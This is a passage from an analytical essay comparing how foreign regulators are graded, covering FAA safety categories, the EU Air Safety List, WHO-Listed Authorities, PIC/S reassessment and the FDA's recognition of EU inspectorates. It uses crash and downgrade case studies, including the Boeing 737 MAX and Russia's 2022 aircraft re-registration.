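| | FAA Category 2 | EU country-wide ban |
|---|---|---|
| Existing flights | Continue under closer inspection | Stop |
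| New flights | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Countries whose airlines do not fly there | Usually no grade | On the list if oversight is inadequate |
| Exceptions for single airlines | None for their own aircraft | Possible |
| Aircraft and crew leased from an approved airline | Allowed | Allowed |
| Decision | FAA | Commission, after hearing national experts |

According to Gate Checked, Surinam Airways stopped its flights to Amsterdam after the 2025 ban, retired its long-haul aircraft and began leasing aircraft with crews from other airlines. Under the American rules, it could have kept its own aircraft on the route.

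The EU's approach is easier to defend on safety grounds because it does not leave passengers on existing routes exposed. But officials may hesitate to impose such a severe measure. A freeze on growth costs a large airline some future income, whereas an EU ban could end most of its long-haul business overnight, and its government would fight hard to prevent that. The Commission may therefore be more willing to ban all airlines from countries with few flights to Europe. The list's composition is consistent with this, but it could also reflect weaker oversight, since countries with few long-haul flights tend to have poorly funded regulators.

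The EU and FAA lists hardly overlap. None of the 16 countries was in Category 2 on the FAA's April 2025 list. Some may have met the FAA's standard, and others may have had no grade.

The EU can also list airlines from countries with no flights to Europe, which the Commission says it does to warn people who travel elsewhere. The Commission published a survey with its June update, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), in which half of Europeans said they knew about the list, but only 12 per cent check it before flying. Eight per cent said they would book with a listed airline. That is only what people expect to do, and someone who has to cross the DRC may find no other airline.

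The law helps some travellers who never look at the list. When a journey starts in the EU, the seller must tell the passenger which airline will operate each flight. If a listed airline will operate any flight under the same contract, even one outside the EU, the passenger can refuse it and ask for a refund or another route. These rules don't cover a tourist who buys a separate ticket after landing in Tanzania.

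### Does a country-wide ban punish good airlines?

In June 2025, a well-run Tanzanian airline lost the chance to fly to Europe because of its regulator. Eze notes that a country-wide ban does not mean every airline in the country has failed an inspection.

The procedure adds to the unfairness. When the Commission plans to ban several airlines from one country, it has to disclose its evidence only to their regulator. An airline may therefore depend on that regulator, which the Commission distrusts, to pass on the warning in time for the airline to reply within 10 working days. In June 2026 the Commission said it had informed the airlines directly or through their regulators, and had offered them access to the documents and a hearing.

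The best argument for a country-wide ban, as for any grade given to a regulator, is that somebody has to keep checking each airline, and the Commission has just concluded that the country's regulator does not do this reliably. A ban on named airlines would also be easy to avoid, because a weak regulator could give the same owners a new certificate under another name. A country-wide ban prevents this by covering certificates that the regulator has not issued yet.

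But the reply is weaker because the EU has EASA, which can assess an airline and keep monitoring it. The EU's treatment of Angola shows that exceptions can work. The Commission banned the national airline, TAAG, in 2007 and all other Angolan airlines in 2008. In 2009 it replaced TAAG's ban with restrictions, which it lifted in 2019 along with the ban on a second airline, Heli Malongo. EASA has had to keep monitoring TAAG since then. According to Europalov, EASA began suspending the airline's authorisation in April 2025 and dropped the suspension in June.

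Doing this for one or two airlines in a country seems reasonable, but if EASA did it for all 34 named Tanzanian airlines, it would be doing the Tanzanian regulator's job at European expense.

Exceptions may also reduce the pressure on the government. Once TAAG could fly to Europe again, Angola had less to gain from fixing its oversight of its other airlines. Those airlines have now been on the list for 18 years, though there may be other reasons for that. The FAA relies on the same pressure when it expects frozen airlines to complain to their governments.

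On balance, the objection supports creating a clearer way to earn an exception more than it supports ending country-wide bans. An airline that can show EASA it is safe should be able to ask for an exception and get an answer by a fixed date. It currently has no formal right to start the process, so its best hope is a member state willing to make the request.

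## Renewing recognition on a schedule: WHO-Listed Authorities and PIC/S

Kyrgyzstan's airlines spent twenty years on the EU Air Safety List partly because the EU had no deadline for reassessing the country. Good ratings can go unchecked in the same way. A country keeps the FAA's Category 1 rating until the FAA finds a reason to reassess it, and Costa Rica kept its high ICAO score for eight years. Medicines regulators have tried to solve this by scheduling checks in advance. WHO gives each new listing an end date, and PIC/S members audit one another's factory inspectorates every few years.

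### From membership of a club to an evaluation

WHO-Listed Authorities replaced "stringent regulatory authorities". Organisations that buy medicines for poorer countries needed a short list of regulators whose approvals they could accept. The Global Fund, which pays for the treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, published the first definition of a stringent regulatory authority in 2008, according to WHO's listing policy (2021). The definition was based on membership of what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body in which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards.

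Membership was easy to check and probably a fair guide at first, since the members were large agencies in rich countries. But ICH had no mandate to assess whether a regulator worked well. When ICH changed its structure in 2015, WHO closed the "stringent" label to newcomers. Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, counted as stringent through a legal agreement with an ICH member. Singapore did not, although WHO had placed its regulator at the top of WHO's scale.

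*WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework* (2024), a study by staff of WHO's regulation department, lists further complaints. Nearly all the stringent authorities were in the industrialised north, and the label covered every product and every part of a regulator's work without any open evaluation. Devex, a news service on international aid, reports that WHO's member states asked for a replacement label that other regulators could earn.

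By the end of 2025 WHO had evaluated all the former stringent authorities and listed them all. One would expect this result if they really were good regulators, but also if WHO found it awkward to fail the United States or Japan, so the result alone can't show which is true. WHO also let candidates with enough existing evidence go through a shorter evaluation, which saves work but makes an unexpected result less likely. So far the clearest gain is that regulators outside the original group, such as those of Singapore, South Korea and Indonesia, could be listed.

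### The four maturity levels

WHO first measures a regulator with its Global Benchmarking Tool, which it introduced in 2016. The tool covers the national system as a whole and eight functions:

- registration and marketing authorisation, the decision to let a medicine be sold;
- vigilance, the monitoring of side effects;
- market surveillance and control, which includes finding substandard and fake products on sale;
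- licensing of manufacturers and other firms;
- inspection;
- laboratory testing;
- oversight of clinical trials;
- lot release, the checking of individual batches of vaccine.

The result is a maturity level, an idea that WHO adapted from an international standard on quality management.

| Level | State of the regulatory system |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements exist |
| 2 | The system is still developing and performs essential functions only in part |
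| 3 | The system is stable, works well and is integrated |
| 4 | The system performs at an advanced level and keeps improving |

WHO's member states have made level 3 their target. WHO estimated in 2025 that two out of three national regulators had not reached it, so most countries will need to rely on others' work for years. Ethiopia reached level 3 that year for medicines and imported vaccines, according to the WHO annual report *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026).

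A maturity level, like an ICAO score, mainly describes whether the parts of a system exist. A WHO official interviewed for the 2024 study said that WHO designed the benchmarking tool to build capacity and never meant it to guide purchases. Another participant, from a donor organisation, distinguished having a capacity at one moment from performing well. WHO therefore added a second test for regulators that want others to rely on them.

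### What the performance evaluation adds

A candidate needs level 3 overall and must also meet the relevant level 4 indicators for each function in which it seeks a listing. WHO and the regulator then agree on a written plan for the performance evaluation, which examines the regulator's actual work and how consistent it is over time. The instructions are in WHO's 272-page *Manual for the performance evaluation of regulatory authorities*.

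Marketing authorisation illustrates the difference. According to *Implementing the WHO-listed authority framework*, a WHO presentation to manufacturers (Salvati, 2024), the benchmarking tool has 31 sub-indicators for this function at levels 1 to 3, covering matters such as law, staff, money and written procedures. To be listed, a regulator must also meet three more sub-indicators at level 4 and three performance indicators. Experts also read two or three of the regulator's own assessments of medicines and judge them on 24 points.

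| What the experts judge | Points |
|---|---|
| Handling of the application | 3 |
| Quality of the assessment report | 11 |
| Completeness of the report | 4 |
| Scientific rigour (clinical, manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal data) | 3 |
| Scientific opinion reached | 1 |
| Follow-up | 2 |

Finished assessments are better evidence than the manual that tells staff how to write them, because an expert who knows the medicine can see whether the assessor noticed a weak clinical trial. The report accounts for 15 of the 24 points, although the number of points need not match their weight. The sample is small. A regulator that could choose its own files would offer its best, so WHO would learn more by picking them itself.

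Regulators told the interviewers that they had set up special teams for the evaluation and struggled to combine it with their normal duties. Some also had trouble with national confidentiality laws, because WHO expects openness about regulatory decisions. Salvati reports that stakeholders called the scheme unclear, convoluted, risky and resource-intensive. In response to the complaint about resources, she says that WHO does not expect every regulator to seek a listing now.

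### Trusting a regulator for some functions only

The FAA gives a foreign authority one grade, and failure in one critical element lowers that grade for everything. WHO can list a regulator for only one type of product or only some functions. As of July 2025, for example, the United Kingdom's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) was listed for every function except market surveillance and control (WHO, 2025).

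| Regulator | Medicines | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration | All seven functions | All eight functions |
| UK MHRA | Six, without market surveillance and control | Seven, with the same gap |
| Singapore's Health Sciences Authority | All seven functions | Not listed |

A small country can therefore cite the WHO list when it relies on the MHRA's assessment of a new cancer drug or its inspection of a factory, but not when it relies on the MHRA's policing of products on sale. This matters little to most users of the list, because British checks on British pharmacies protect British patients. The gap doesn't prove that the MHRA failed, since regulators choose which functions to apply for and the MHRA may not have applied for this one.

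WHO announced Indonesia's listing in December 2025, and it covers only vaccines. The country's regulator had reached level 3 for vaccines in 2018, according to The Jakarta Post's *BPOM's global recognition* (2026), so the listing took about seven more years. The article is a celebratory opinion piece, but the dates give some idea of how long it can take to get from level 3 to a listing.

The main advantage of listing by function is that a downgrade could be narrow. If a regulator's laboratory failed, WHO could in principle remove only the listing for laboratory testing. The FAA has no such option, which may be one reason its downgrades are rare. But a regulator's functions depend on one another. A regulator that no longer inspects clinical trials properly, for example, will sooner or later approve a medicine based on bad data. Before removing a single function, WHO would have to decide which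 others were affected.

Salvati also warns that users may find partial listings hard to follow. In late 2024 this was mostly a future problem, because 34 of the 36 listed authorities were listed for every function for both medicines and vaccines. The British and Indonesian listings have since made it slightly more immediate. A buyer now has to check what a regulator is listed for as well as whether it is listed.

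When regulators rely on one another, a weak assessment can pass from one to the next. One rule limits this danger by barring an authority from being listed for a function it leaves entirely to someone else, unless a legal arrangement delegates that function to another country's regulator. A listed authority may still rely on others for particular tasks.

### Five years, and then no end date

The policy sets out what happens once a regulator is on the list:

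1. Publication. WHO publishes the scope of the listing, the evidence it reviewed, the process it followed and the date on which the listing runs out.
2. First term. The listing is valid for five years, unless WHO extends it.
3. Renewal. WHO renews the listing through a "risk-based" process, which means that it looks hardest where it sees most reason for doubt.
4. Monitoring. A renewed listing has no end date. WHO monitors the regulator continuously instead, again according to risk.
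5. Re-evaluation. If a change or event raises enough concern that the regulator no longer meets the requirements, WHO re-evaluates it, concentrating on the issues of concern.
6. De-listing. After an evaluation and discussions with the regulator and an advisory group, WHO can remove the regulator. It then publishes the removal and the reasons for it.

The expiry date is useful because a listing ends unless WHO acts to renew it, but this works only once. After renewal, the listing continues unless WHO acts to end it, just as a Category 1 rating continues unless the FAA acts. Switzerland's listing comes up for renewal in November 2028. If WHO renews it and then sees no cause for concern, that renewal could still support the listing in 2045.

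The switch to monitoring probably makes sense for WHO's workload, but monitoring is better suited to sudden decline than to gradual decline. Somebody will report a mass resignation or a scandal over a contaminated medicine. When a regulator loses a few good assessors every year and replaces them with beginners, there is no single event to report, so WHO would have to spot the trend in staff figures or in the quality of recent assessments. An end date would force WHO to look at such a regulator. WHO could have kept the end date and made each later renewal shorter than the first.

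WHO may also struggle to monitor as closely as the policy implies. Its regulation department lost 35 experienced staff in the 2025 reorganisation, which the department's director, Rogério Gaspar, called a considerable loss of knowledge and capacity. The 33 authorities that WHO listed in May 2024 are also all due for renewal in June 2029, although the European ones should take less work because they belong to a single network that WHO evaluated together.

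No listing has reached its first renewal, so nobody knows how strict WHO will be. The first renewals, for South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland, are due in November 2028. WHO expanded South Korea's vaccine listing in July 2025 without moving that date. This is a sensible precedent, because a regulator could otherwise put off its renewal by adding one function at a time.

### What the outside advisers can and cannot do

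WHO grades the regulators of its own member governments. Some participants in the 2024 study worried about political pressure, especially from governments that want a listing to support their own drug industry. As a safeguard, WHO takes advice from an outside group before it lists or removes a regulator.

Under its terms of reference (WHO, 2022), the group has 15 unpaid members who serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from any government. They serve three-year terms, at most two in a row, and must declare their interests. The group normally decides by consensus, and its report records any minority opinion.

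The group's independence has limits. WHO chooses the members and can end an appointment at any time if WHO's interests require it. WHO also keeps full control over the final decision and over whether to publish the group's reports. The policy describes the group as recommending whether to list or remove a regulator, but the terms of reference give it the narrower task of advising whether the evidence supports what WHO already recommends.

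The group can object if WHO wants to remove a regulator without good evidence, though WHO may overrule it. But it normally meets when WHO asks it to, and its terms give it no power to open a case, so it can do little if WHO ignores a regulator that is getting worse. A simple improvement would be to let a few members together require a re-evaluation.

### Has WHO removed anyone?

WHO does not appear to have removed any listed authority up to the end of 2025. It had 36 in November 2024. In 2025 it added Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which brought the total to 39, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025). Australia and Indonesia then raised it to 41, in 38 member states. These additions account for the whole increase, so WHO could have removed an authority only if it had also added one without announcing it.

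This record is weak evidence of how strict WHO is, because the oldest listing dates from October 2023 and regulators rarely collapse within two years of a thorough evaluation. WHO also has an incentive to avoid removals, since many countries act on its list. In November 2025 Zambia's regulator used a listed authority's assessment to approve lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, in 12 working days. Zimbabwe's did the same in 18. Removing a major regulator would slow such approvals in countries that had done nothing wrong. Each country decides whether to use the list, though, and could keep relying on a regulator that WHO had removed.

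### The March 2027 deadline

The transitional list is a more immediate test. WHO created it in 2022 so that buyers could keep relying on familiar regulators while WHO evaluated them. The *List of transitional WLAs* had 57 entries, counting the EU as one. They included the stringent authorities, regulators at maturity level 3 or 4, and others whose status came from older schemes. Russia and Iran, for example, were listed for vaccines because WHO had judged their regulators "functional" before it introduced the benchmarking tool in 2016.

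Transitional status ends on 31 March 2027. In late 2024, 22 entries remained. Five of those regulators joined the full list in 2025, which leaves 17 if WHO made no changes in 2026:

- Latin America: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba and Mexico;
- Africa: Egypt, Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania;
- Asia: China, India, Iran, Thailand and Viet Nam;
- Europe: Russia and Serbia.

WHO aims for each of these regulators to have either a full listing or maturity level 3 or 4 by the deadline. Some already have one of those maturity levels, so they would keep some standing even if they were not fully listed by then. For the others, missing the deadline would work as a downgrade, but WHO would not have to accuse them of failing because the stated reason would be that they had not completed the evaluation in time.

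The same feature makes an extension tempting. Salvati lists supply disruption among the risks of the short transition, along with regulators' scarce resources and differing priorities. If WHO moves the date for a few important vaccine producers, other regulators will reasonably expect it to move the renewals from 2028 as well.

WHO has started a second transitional list, for medical devices. The 1 July version (WHO, 2026) has 12 entries, including China, Russia and the United States. WHO compiled it from the authorities it already recognised when assessing devices and from the management committee of IMDRF, the device regulators' forum. WHO built the scheme to replace membership with evaluation, but for devices it has started with membership again. It presents this as temporary, but the five years start only when it publishes its guidance on evaluating device regulators, so any delay in the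 guidance also delays the end date.

Regulators cannot be sure that the wording of the policy for devices is final. The rules described above are in the second edition of WHO's listing policy, which adds devices. The edition's copyright page is still dated 2021, although the text cites an estimate from 2025. WHO is evidently using the text already, since the July 2026 device list links to it as the policy document, but the file name marks it as a draft.

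### The US FDA after the United States left WHO

The United States left WHO in January 2026. Its medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had been on WHO's list since May 2024. The listing covers every function and is due for renewal in June 2029.

The regulator does not seem to have lost its standing when its country left WHO. It was on the device list of July 2026, about five months after the withdrawal. This is good evidence that WHO does not treat withdrawal as a disqualification, though weaker evidence about the separate medicines list. WHO's policy also supports this view. A member state has to request a listing, but the grounds for removal concern the regulator's work, which withdrawal does not make worse. WHO had also already listed the regulator of a non-member, Liechtenstein, as part of the European network.

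The difficulty is more likely to come at renewal. WHO will need evidence from inside the American agency, some of it confidential, and a government that has left WHO may see no reason to provide it. WHO would then have to let the listing lapse or renew it mostly on public evidence, and either choice would weaken the scheme. Letting it lapse would mean advising countries to stop relying on a regulator that many of them will keep using anyway, while renewing it on limited evidence would show that the most important regulators get easier treatment. An expiry date puts pressure only on a regulator that wants to stay on the list, and the American agency can do without the listing more easily than Indonesia's can.

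### PIC/S: inspectors judging inspectors

The members of PIC/S check that medicine factories follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules on matters such as cleanliness, testing and record-keeping.

An applicant to PIC/S first describes its laws, staff, training and procedures in a questionnaire. Inspectors from member authorities study the answers, then visit the applicant and watch its inspectors at work in factories. A committee of the members decides whether to admit the applicant, often after several years of corrections.

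Watching an inspection is probably the best single test of an inspectorate. A visitor who knows the subject can spot a leaking pipe or a suspicious test record and check whether the local inspector notices it. Few documents would show what the inspector missed. The FAA's assessors, by contrast, usually visit an airline only to see how it and its regulator deal with each other.

PIC/S also reassesses existing members through its Joint Reassessment Programme. Auditors from other members judge whether an inspectorate still meets the requirements for entry. They look at its legal powers, the training and number of its inspectors, the quality of its inspection reports, its action against companies that break the rules, and its quality controls. The EU runs a similar scheme, the Joint Audit Programme, in which national inspectorates in Europe audit one another. The two programmes share their methods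 so that a European inspectorate does not have to undergo nearly the same audit twice.

When a reassessment finds failings, the inspectorate normally agrees on corrections and reports back. PIC/S can withdraw only membership, and it is unclear whether it has ever publicly suspended a member for failing a reassessment. An absence of suspensions could mean that members all correct their faults in time, or that their colleagues prefer to give them another year. A regulator outside the group cannot tell which, because the membership list is unchanged in both cases. It would learn much more if PIC/S published the date and main findings of each reassessment, as WHO promises to publish its reasons for removing a regulator.

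PIC/S membership can still matter elsewhere because other graders can use the evidence. In its policy, WHO tells evaluators to consider earlier audits by organisations it recognises, and it counts PIC/S guidelines among the international standards for regulators.

### How the US FDA judged Europe's inspectorates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) belongs to PIC/S, as do most EU inspectorates, but it did not consider their membership enough reason to replace its own factory inspections with theirs. A 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU provided for mutual recognition of inspections, but the two sides never fully implemented the part on medicines. A 2012 US law gave the FDA clearer powers to rely on foreign inspections.

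From 2014 its staff observed the EU's joint audits, in which inspectors from some member states examined another's inspectorate. The agency then assessed each national authority separately, reviewing the country's laws, including those on conflicts of interest, and the authority's inspection procedures, training records and samples of inspection reports. The agency recognised only eight authorities when the revised agreement took effect in November 2017. It added the others in stages and finished in July 2019.

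The staged approach was slow, but it let recognition begin before every country was ready. It also avoided a weakness in WHO's later evaluation of the same regulators. WHO assessed them as one network and listed them on the same day for the same functions, so a good average could hide a small member that was struggling. WHO can defend this choice because European regulators share a legal framework, but inspectors work for national agencies with their own budgets and vacancies.

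Both sides kept the right to conduct their own inspections, and either can suspend its recognition of a particular inspectorate. The American agency could therefore correct a mistake without ending the whole agreement.

Brazil uses a simpler version of country-by-country trust. Its regulator, ANVISA, gives foreign inspectorates partial or full trust, according to Mondaq's *ANVISA Amends Reliance Procedure For GMP Certification* (2026). Rules it published in June 2026 standardise how it adds and excludes authorities, and give regional inspectorates in countries such as Germany and Spain the same trust as the central authority. This spares companies rejections over which office signed a report, but it assumes that every region inspects equally well. The American agency declined to make that kind of assumption about the EU.

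### Which method notices decline first, and which spares friends

The methods differ in how long a decline can last before someone has to look, and in who might prefer not to see it.

| Method | Longest wait for a scheduled check | Who may be tempted to be lenient |
|---|---|---|
| WHO listing | Five years at first, then no limit | WHO, because its members' governments are affected |
| PIC/S reassessment | Several years | Auditors whose own inspectorate will face an audit too |
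| ICAO audit | No fixed limit | ICAO, which depends on states to host its audits |
| FAA assessment | No fixed limit for a visit, though staff review the risk every year | Officials who also have trade and diplomatic interests to consider |

If a regulator starts to decline at a random point in a five-year term, its next renewal will be two and a half years away on average. That is too long to catch a sudden loss of staff, but much better than having no renewal date. Shorter terms would help, but the grader would have to either do full evaluations more often or use lighter renewals, which may miss the decline.

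Peer reviewers probably hear of trouble first, because inspectors from different countries train together and read one another's reports. They will know when a respected colleague leaves or a report looks careless. But the same contacts make them reluctant to act. An auditor who fails a neighbouring inspectorate this year may be audited by its staff next year, and the scandal would also damage a scheme on which the auditor's own reputation depends. It is reasonable to expect that peer reviewers will notice problems early but be slow to penalise them. No published series of failed reassessments exists to test this.

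An outside auditor has fewer colleagues it might want to go easy on. However, it knows less between visits, and its audits can be delayed, as ICAO's have been. The FAA and the FDA have another reason to be strict, because the passengers and patients at risk are American. When they are lenient, trade interests are a more likely cause than loyalty to colleagues.

An expiry date can offset some of this reluctance. Under peer review or an outside audit, an official has to accuse a foreign colleague of failing. When a listing expires, the listed regulator has to present evidence to renew it, and officials who would never accuse a colleague can decline the renewal. This only works if extensions are rare and public, because otherwise officials under pressure can give the regulator more time.

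The American assessment of Europe's inspectorates combined these methods well. European peers gathered the detailed knowledge while the FDA observed, which made it harder for them to go easy on one another. The FDA made the final decision, and it would have to answer to American patients if an inspectorate turned out to be weak. The main gap is that recognition has no automatic end date, so it lasts until someone decides to suspend it.

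## Checking whether downgrades came before or after the harm

An expiry date or a peer audit is worthwhile only if it catches a failing regulator before people are hurt. The medicines schemes are too new, or publish too little, to test this. The FAA has graded foreign aviation regulators for more than thirty years, long enough to check whether the audit or the crash usually came first.

### Crashes that came first

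On 25 January 1990, a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel while approaching New York and hit a hillside on Long Island, killing 73 people. John Goglia, who later served on the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, described the findings in AIN's *U.S. Safety Ratings of Foreign Countries Are Meaningless* (2012). The pilots had not declared a fuel emergency in the way international standards require. The airline had also stopped tracking the flight once it left Medellín, which US airlines are not allowed to do.

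An inspector checking the aircraft in New York could not have seen that second failure. Only Colombia's regulator could regularly check how Avianca's ground staff managed its flights, and the United States had no system for finding out whether it did so. The FAA formally set up IASA in August 1992, 31 months after the crash.

The EU Air Safety List also followed crashes. Pierobon (2016) names airlines from Egypt, Tunisia, Colombia, Peru and Indonesia whose accidents in the early 2000s killed European citizens. The European Commission concluded that poor oversight by the airlines and their authorities was a common factor, and the European Parliament approved the law behind the list in December 2005.

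Indonesia kept its American grade after the accident on Pierobon's list, a Mandala Airlines crash in 2005. Then an Adam Air jet crashed into the sea on 1 January 2007, killing all 102 people on board, and a Garuda jet overran the runway at Yogyakarta on 7 March, killing 21. Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin (2021), in *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia*, date the FAA's downgrade to April 2007 and the EU's ban to June. Indonesia did not regain Category 1 until August 2016. Its regulator is very unlikely to have lost its capacity between January and April 2007, so a thorough audit in 2006 would probably have found mostly the same weaknesses.

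Pakistan's aviation safety rating was downgraded after a fatal crash, but a pilot licensing scandal did more to harm its standing than the crash did. A Pakistan International Airlines jet crashed in Karachi on 22 May 2020, killing 97 of the 99 people on board. A month later the aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's pilots held suspect licences, in some cases because another person had sat their exams. EASA suspended the airline's authorisation to fly to the EU from 1 July, and the FAA moved Pakistan to Category 2 the same month.

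Pakistan later cleared many of those pilots, so the minister's number was too high. But foreign graders learned about the fraud from his speech, along with the public. Their methods were poorly suited to finding it, because a licence obtained by cheating looks the same as one obtained honestly. An auditor would have had to compare exam dates with flight records to find pilots who were flying during their own exams.

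EASA lifted its suspension in November 2024. Pakistan's Category 2 grade from the FAA had already disappeared, with less explanation. In September 2023, Fodor's listed the Category 2 countries as Bangladesh, Russia, Thailand, Venezuela and the Eastern Caribbean group, without Pakistan. The FAA may have dropped Pakistan as inactive because it had no regular flights to the United States, but a traveller reading the list could not tell whether that was the reason or Pakistan's safety oversight had improved.

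### Audits that came first

No crash set off the downgrades of India, Thailand, Mexico or the Philippines. The Philippines had no major air accident in the year before the FAA downgraded it in January 2008, or in the year after, according to *The impact of government failure on tourism in the Philippines* (Manuela and de Vera, 2015).

| Country | First event | FAA downgrade | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
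| Indonesia | Crashes, January and March 2007 | April 2007 | Under two months from the second crash |
| Pakistan | Crash, May 2020 | July 2020 | Under two months |
| Mexico | FAA reassessment begins, October 2020 | May 2021 | Seven months |
| Thailand | ICAO audit, January 2015 | December 2015 | Eleven months |
| India | FAA doubts about inspector numbers, 2009 | January 2014 | More than four years |

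The FAA acted within two months when people had died, but took between seven months and several years when the evidence came from auditors. Part of the difference is reasonable, because an authority deserves a chance to correct what an audit finds, and five cases are too few to establish a rule. But if grades are meant to prevent harm, the pattern is a bad one, because the FAA moved most slowly when it still had time to prevent harm.

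India's case shows the risk of delaying a downgrade. On 22 May 2010, after the FAA's first warning, an Air India Express jet overran the runway at Mangalore and 158 people died. The inquiry blamed the captain for continuing a bad approach, so we can't say that more inspectors would have saved them. The FAA reviewed India's regulator two months after the crash and left it in Category 1 for another three and a half years.

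Sometimes one grader's audit serves as a warning to others. The EU banned Philippine airlines in 2010, more than two years after the FAA's downgrade. It had little reason to hurry, because no Philippine airline had flown to the EU since 1999, according to eTurboNews. The Inquirer column *How safe are our skies?* says Japan and South Korea also used the foreign findings to stop Philippine airlines from expanding there.

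Crashes and audits are harder to separate than the table suggests. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA chose ten countries a year to visit, out of 53 whose airlines flew to the United States, using a risk score that included accident investigation reports. A crash can therefore lead to an audit, which then looks like the first step towards a downgrade.

Successful warnings are also hard to count. According to Sarmidi and colleagues, Malaysia came close to a downgrade after an FAA audit in 2003 but dealt with the concerns in time. It kept Category 1 until November 2019. Perhaps the pressure in 2003 prevented an accident, but there would be no record of that. For the same reason, it is hard to tell a downgrade that saved lives from one that was unnecessary.

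### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA also approves aircraft designs, and much of the world relied on its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. The country where an aircraft is designed examines the design first, and other countries then issue their own approvals after a more limited check. Formally this is reliance, but in practice it is sometimes close to recognition.

The FAA approved the first version of the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Jakarta. Nine days later the FAA ordered that the flight manual tell pilots what to do if the system wrongly pushed the nose down, but the FAA and other authorities let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX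 crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people.

China grounded the aircraft the next day. The EU and many other countries followed on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. For about two days, regulators that had accepted the FAA's judgement on the aircraft for two years openly overruled it.

The FAA then invited nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU, to join FAA and NASA staff in examining its work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports their findings. The team had about five months and spent two weeks on the compliance documents that Boeing held. The FAA set the review's scope, which excluded the decision on when the aircraft could fly again.

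The panel concluded that the FAA had followed its procedure for modified aircraft, which lets a manufacturer exclude unchanged parts of an old design from the new assessment. Some of the rules that applied to the 737 MAX dated from the original 737 of 1967. The procedure worked for single changes, but it did not adequately cover their combined effect or how pilots would respond. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, asked whether poor communication had helped to hide that MCAS had changed from a fairly harmless system to a much more aggressive one.

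This result is a problem for any scheme that grades regulators on whether they follow their own procedures. An auditor could have checked how the FAA applied its rule for modified aircraft and given the agency a good mark, because the fault was in the rule.

The panel also found weaknesses that a grader might have noticed earlier. The FAA had too few specialists on the project, and they did not know enough about MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of its employees whom the FAA had authorised to approve design changes. So a foreign regulator that relied on the FAA was relying partly on Boeing's staff. It probably knew that the FAA delegated such work, but had no easy way to learn how well the delegation was working.

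Foreign authorities made their own decisions after the FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. The EU's agency did its own assessment and approved the aircraft in January 2021, with some conditions of its own, and China waited until December 2021. They could take that time because the aircraft were grounded, whereas an open-weight AI model would have stayed in use during the reviews.

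### Why peers rarely mark down a leading regulator

AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the review a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy. But no authority had formally lowered its trust in the FAA before the crashes, and authorities responded afterwards by checking particular aircraft more closely.

One reason is that the FAA's record looked excellent. Hart noted in the letter that US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. A foreign official who proposed a downgrade in 2017 would have had to argue against that record with evidence about staffing on one project, and probably did not have that evidence. Fatal accidents are so rare that a regulator's record can stay good through several years of weaker work.

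Downgrades also affect the country that imposes them. A country can stop accepting a small regulator's approvals with hardly any effect on its own airlines and passengers, but if it stops accepting the FAA's, it has to examine every new Boeing in full or do without it. Few authorities have the engineers to do that, and the ones that do, such as the EU's, want the FAA to keep accepting their approvals of Airbus aircraft. The regulators that knew the FAA best therefore had the most to lose from a dispute with it.

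The usual grading tools didn't suit this case either. The FAA grades only foreign authorities, and the EU list covers airlines. ICAO does audit the United States, but its score averages hundreds of answers, so one overstretched design project would barely change it.

Other regulators could instead have lowered their trust in small steps, for instance by fully rechecking one novel system on each new aircraft. They could have chosen MCAS, but only if they had learned that it had changed. Applying a sampling rule to every regulator would also spare officials from accusing a powerful partner.

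### Russia in 2022: a downgrade with no flights to stop

Russia's airlines operated more than 500 foreign-owned aircraft when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Many were on the registers of Ireland and Bermuda, which were responsible for their airworthiness. Western sanctions required the owners to end the leases. Russia then passed a law that let its airlines register the aircraft in Russia, and they did so for more than 350 of them, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Unlawful Seizure*. Ireland and Bermuda reportedly withdrew the airworthiness certificates because their inspectors could no longer reach the aircraft.

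Under the Chicago Convention, an aircraft can be registered in only one country at a time. This rule determines which country must make sure the aircraft is safe. If two countries both claim an aircraft, or each expects the other to look after it, its certificate is no longer very informative. ICAO (2022) gave this as the reason double registration is a safety matter as well as a legal one.

The Royal Gazette's *Bermuda, Russia in ‘tug of war’ over aircraft supervision* reports that Russia argued in response that Bermuda should remove the aircraft from its register, and that moving them had allowed Russian officials to oversee them. Russian inspectors could now reach the aircraft and Bermuda's could not. But ICAO had asked Russia to prove that Bermuda had released the aircraft, and Russia had added them to its own register without doing so.

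ICAO handled the case without a visit. It sent Russia a mandatory information request on 28 March, and its committee that reviews safety concerns met on the case on 26 May, according to an ICAO working paper. A Russian paper for the same Assembly, published by ICAO (2025), gives 15 June as the date ICAO notified other states of the concern. The process took 79 days from request to notification, far less time than ICAO usually takes to schedule an audit. A grader can evidently act fast when the question is narrow and the state cannot produce a document it should have.

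The FAA had already moved Russia to Category 2 on 21 April. FAA (2022) said that Russia's regulator did not comply with ICAO standards. O'Connor's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating* reported that the agency gave no more specific reason and that no airline was flying scheduled services between Russia and the United States. An FAA chronology shows that the United States had closed its airspace to Russian aircraft weeks earlier.

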